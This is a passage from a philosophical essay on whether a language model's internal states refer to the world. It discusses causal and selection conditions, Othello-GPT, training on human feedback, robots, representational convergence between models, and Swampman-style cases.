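Only referential grounding answers the octopus worry. A stored image of a flash is another representation, and we would still have to explain what makes it an image of lightning. This is also their objection to Harnad's scheme for giving symbols meaning. Links between words lead only to other words, the meaning of a database entry also has to be explained, and two speakers can agree on what a word refers to only if it can refer to something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

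*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the version published in a journal, gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

- **Causal-informational relations.** The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- **A history of selection.** Evolution, learning or training has given the state the function of carrying this information.

These conditions come from theories like Ruth Millikan's, and neither mentions experience. A language model meets the causal condition fairly easily. People who saw lightning wrote about it, and the model learned from what they wrote. Most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Texts also preserve some of the order of the world, as when "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists events in the order they happened.

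The condition about history is harder to meet, because a state can carry information without having the function of carrying it. The number of umbrellas in a street carries information about rain, but people don't carry umbrellas to indicate rain. A model's states can refer to lightning only if its training favoured them because they carried information about lightning.

### Predicting the next word

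In the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts it according to the error

−ln P(the word that actually comes next).

If the text continues with "thunder", the error is about 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. The algorithm never compares the model's output with the weather.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can have a function beyond predicting the next word. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. For example, if 1,000 orders of play lead to the same position in a board game, a model can represent the position with one state instead of the 1,000 entries it would need to memorise the games.

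Their best evidence comes from Othello, a game in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT only to predict moves from written records of games. Nobody gave it the rules or a board, but it developed an internal code for the position. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found directions in its vectors that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move.

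The researchers then changed the model's internal encoding of the board while the model was running. Suppose that three squares in a row are mine, yours and empty. I can play on the empty square because this would trap your disc between two of mine. If the researchers change the middle square to "mine", the move should no longer be legal unless it traps a disc in another direction. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered position.

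This is good evidence that the code helps produce the predictions. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, unlike most of what people write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that next-word training may be enough for reference in some limited domains.

### Training on human feedback

They are more confident about the later stage, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. In a simplified version, it works like this:

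1. Judges see two answers to the same question and choose the more accurate one.
2. The training algorithm makes the chosen answer more probable and the other less so.
3. Internal states that helped the model give accurate answers persist.
4. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying information about the facts.

A state with this function can fail at it, so the account leaves room for misrepresentation. Grindrod objects that such a minor adjustment can't give a model intentionality, because models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and having content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content. The reply is fair if their theory of content is right.

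The step from accurate answers to approved answers is more troublesome. If most judges believe lightning never strikes the same place twice, they will prefer an answer that says so, and the algorithm will strengthen whatever states produced it. Those states have misrepresented lightning if their function is to carry information about it, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to carry information about what judges will approve.

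Hutto's account of the frog makes this problem worse. If the frog's mechanism is for catching flies because flies fed the frogs that had it, then the model's states are for winning approval, because approval preserved them. In a common form of training, the approval comes from a second model that predicts what judges would prefer, which puts the states one step further from the weather.

A tracking theorist can point out that judges usually approve of an answer about lightning because they know or have checked the facts. Truth may then explain their approvals better than a list of their opinions would. This seems right for questions that competent judges can check, but where judges share a popular misconception, training may favour states that track opinion. The developers wanted the model to be accurate, but if their wishes settle what the states are for, the content depends on people's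 intentions after all.

### Robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body isn't enough to improve reference, even though a robot seems to avoid this problem because it either picks up the cup or drops it. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request down into simple actions, and a separate controller carries them out. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds, so attaching it to a robot doesn't give its states any new functions.

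Cameras and pictures aren't enough for reference either. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, connects the word "dog" with photographs of dogs. But matching the right caption to the right image doesn't clearly require it to represent dogs themselves, in addition to patterns in pictures. A text-only model trained for accuracy could therefore be a better candidate for reference than a model trained on images.

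Vision-language-action models come closer. Developers train the whole system to turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. Examples include RT-2 and OpenVLA, and in a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These newer models also learn from the positions of the robot's body and records of movements. At least some of their states plausibly persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result, such as getting a cup onto a shelf.

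How much this adds depends on what the training rewards. If a model learns only by copying recorded movements, the algorithm corrects it for departing from the recording, whether or not the robot drops the cup. Training is then linked to success indirectly, through the people who made good recordings. If the robot also practises and its own successes change the model, the cup has a more direct influence on which states persist.

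One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also adjust a feedback controller, such as one that regulates temperature, until its internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, very simple devices refer. A tracking theorist can accept this, much as she accepts that brain cells represent edges without understanding what edges are. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that having states with content doesn't make a model conscious or show that it understands language. Their theory of reference therefore leaves open whether the model contains a thinking subject.

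### When a match with the world is trivial

Several experiments compare the structure of a model's internal states with the structure of something outside language. In work from 2021 and 2022, Ellie Pavlick and others studied colours and directions. Roma Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few colour words paired with points in a colour space, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100] for its amounts of red, green and blue. The models then had to place other colour words in that space. According to Chalmers, this research suggests that text-trained models arrange colours and directions in nearly the same way as models that also learn from images.

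More recent work compares many models at once. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, examine the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this hypothesis, large models come to organise information in similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. The usual test compares how similar each model treats pairs of inputs. To take invented numbers:

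| Pair | Text model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Orange and blue | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Red and blue | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These two models represent colors similarly, because both place red close to orange and far from blue. Huh and colleagues found that such similarity increased as models became larger and better, even between models trained on different kinds of data.

To test for such a match, researchers pair each colour with the internal state that its name or picture produces, and compare the states using a definite measure of similarity, such as the distance between vectors. Red's state might have turned out to be closer to blue's than to orange's, so a match is informative. Newman's objection would make it trivial if researchers could choose any relation they liked after seeing the results. They could then take any of the 11! = 39,916,800 ways to pair eleven colours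 with eleven internal states and find a relation that gives the states the structure of the colours.

Some matches may still be due to chance. If each of 20 unrelated features of a model has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to match some property, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Larger models offer many more chances for such a match. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for a problem of this kind, and that much of the agreement between models then disappeared. The remaining agreement was more local and may reflect the tasks the models perform.

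Even a real match between two models doesn't settle what a state represents. Landau and Keren apply the disjunction problem here. A state that correlates with red things also correlates with a certain pattern of reflected light, with the conditions in which people say "red", and with whatever they mistake for red. The similarity between the models doesn't show which of these the state represents, because both models may be responding to the same mixture.

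Interventions show how a system uses an internal state. If changing the code for an Othello square changes the predicted moves as the rules require, the model is using the code as a record of the position, and the code doesn't merely correlate with the board. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that a structural match doesn't by itself give a model's states content about the world, but could if it plays an appropriate role. On that view, whether text-trained models meet this condition is an open empirical question.

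But interventions don't remove Newman's problem completely. Turning an Othello board through half a circle leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged, so the model's code, and everything the model does with it, fits the board equally well either way round. A state is connected with one corner rather than the opposite one by the square's name, such as "A1", and people's practice of using that name for that corner. And if a computer generated the records without anyone setting up a board, it isn't clear that the state is about a physical corner at all.

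Chalmers (2023) suggests in *Can Large Language Models Think?* that a model could work out the New York subway network from enough questions and answers about how many stops to travel on which line. He says the text doesn't strictly determine what the station names refer to, but a hypothesis about the world may be the best explanation of the text. Inferring that hypothesis can explain how a model might come to know about the subway. But we have to mention the passengers who wrote the text to explain why the model's map is of New York and not of another city with the same connections.

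### Swampman and the copied model

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate, known as Swampman, behaves just like that person but has no history. If content depends on evolution or learning, his states aren't yet about anything.

Landau and Keren think the Swampman case matters for AI because language models didn't evolve either. They recommend the philosopher Nicholas Shea's treatment of it. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. Functions can come from learning and design as well as from biological evolution, so a model's lack of ancestors doesn't rule out its having content.

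Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a Swamp LLM, an untrained model filled with random numbers that happen to match exactly those of a fully trained model. The two models give the same answers to every question, but only the trained model's states refer to anything. Further training could soon give the Swamp LLM's states content too.

They also consider a model that was trained only to predict the next word but by chance ends up with the same weights as a model that also had human feedback. The first model's states have whatever content next-word training can provide, but not the content that only human feedback could give.

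A model keeps its content when it is loaded onto a new computer. The copy has its numbers because the original had them, and training selected those numbers for what they did. An animal inherits its ancestors' functions in roughly the same way. Swamp LLM lacks content because its numbers match a trained model's only by coincidence.

Someone who grounds content in experience will say that a conscious Swampman sees the flash and thinks about it immediately. If Swamp LLM isn't conscious, she can agree that its states lack content, but she would explain this by its lack of experience rather than its lack of a history. Avicenna's floating man is a harder case for the tracking theorist. He too came into existence fully formed, and it is difficult to believe that he needs a few days' practice before he can wonder whether he exists.

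### Determinacy

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can accept most of this causal story and still say that an unconscious model has only derived content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses how a state gets its content with whether the content is its own. The girl's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people, and they are still hers. Defenders will answer that the girl consciously thinks about uranium, and that nothing in an unconscious model corresponds to this.

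Her stronger objection is about what makes reference determinate. Every sentence, rating or successful grasp that involves a rabbit also involves undetached rabbit parts. If only the felt character of a thought can settle which of these it is about, then nothing can settle it for an unconscious model, no matter how long the model is trained.

A tracking theorist can doubt that the feel of a thought determines its content, even in people. Lewis's preference for natural referents would apply to a machine's states as much as to ours, though it gives little reason to choose rabbits over their parts as referents.

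Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and call such worries about determinacy misguided. They regard a theory of representation as a scientific theory, meant to explain how systems succeed and fail. This is a reasonable attitude to whether a model represents rabbits or rabbit parts, because the result of any experiment on the model would be the same either way. But it won't satisfy someone who is sure that her own thought is about rabbits and wants to know why it is.

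The attitude is much less reasonable when the alternatives are truth and approval, because an experiment could distinguish between them. Researchers could ask a model about a popular misconception and look for an internal state that tracks the facts even when the model's answer matches what judges believe. They could then change that state and see which answers change. Landau and Keren recommend studying the inner workings of models for this sort of reason, since what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

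The contents of a model's internal states might not fit any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have "alien" contents, because their training and standards of success differ so much from ours. A state that helps a model write about storms might track a mixture of weather, news reports and readers' expectations. The model's word "lightning" could then refer to lightning because of the people who use the word, even if no state inside the model was about exactly lightning.
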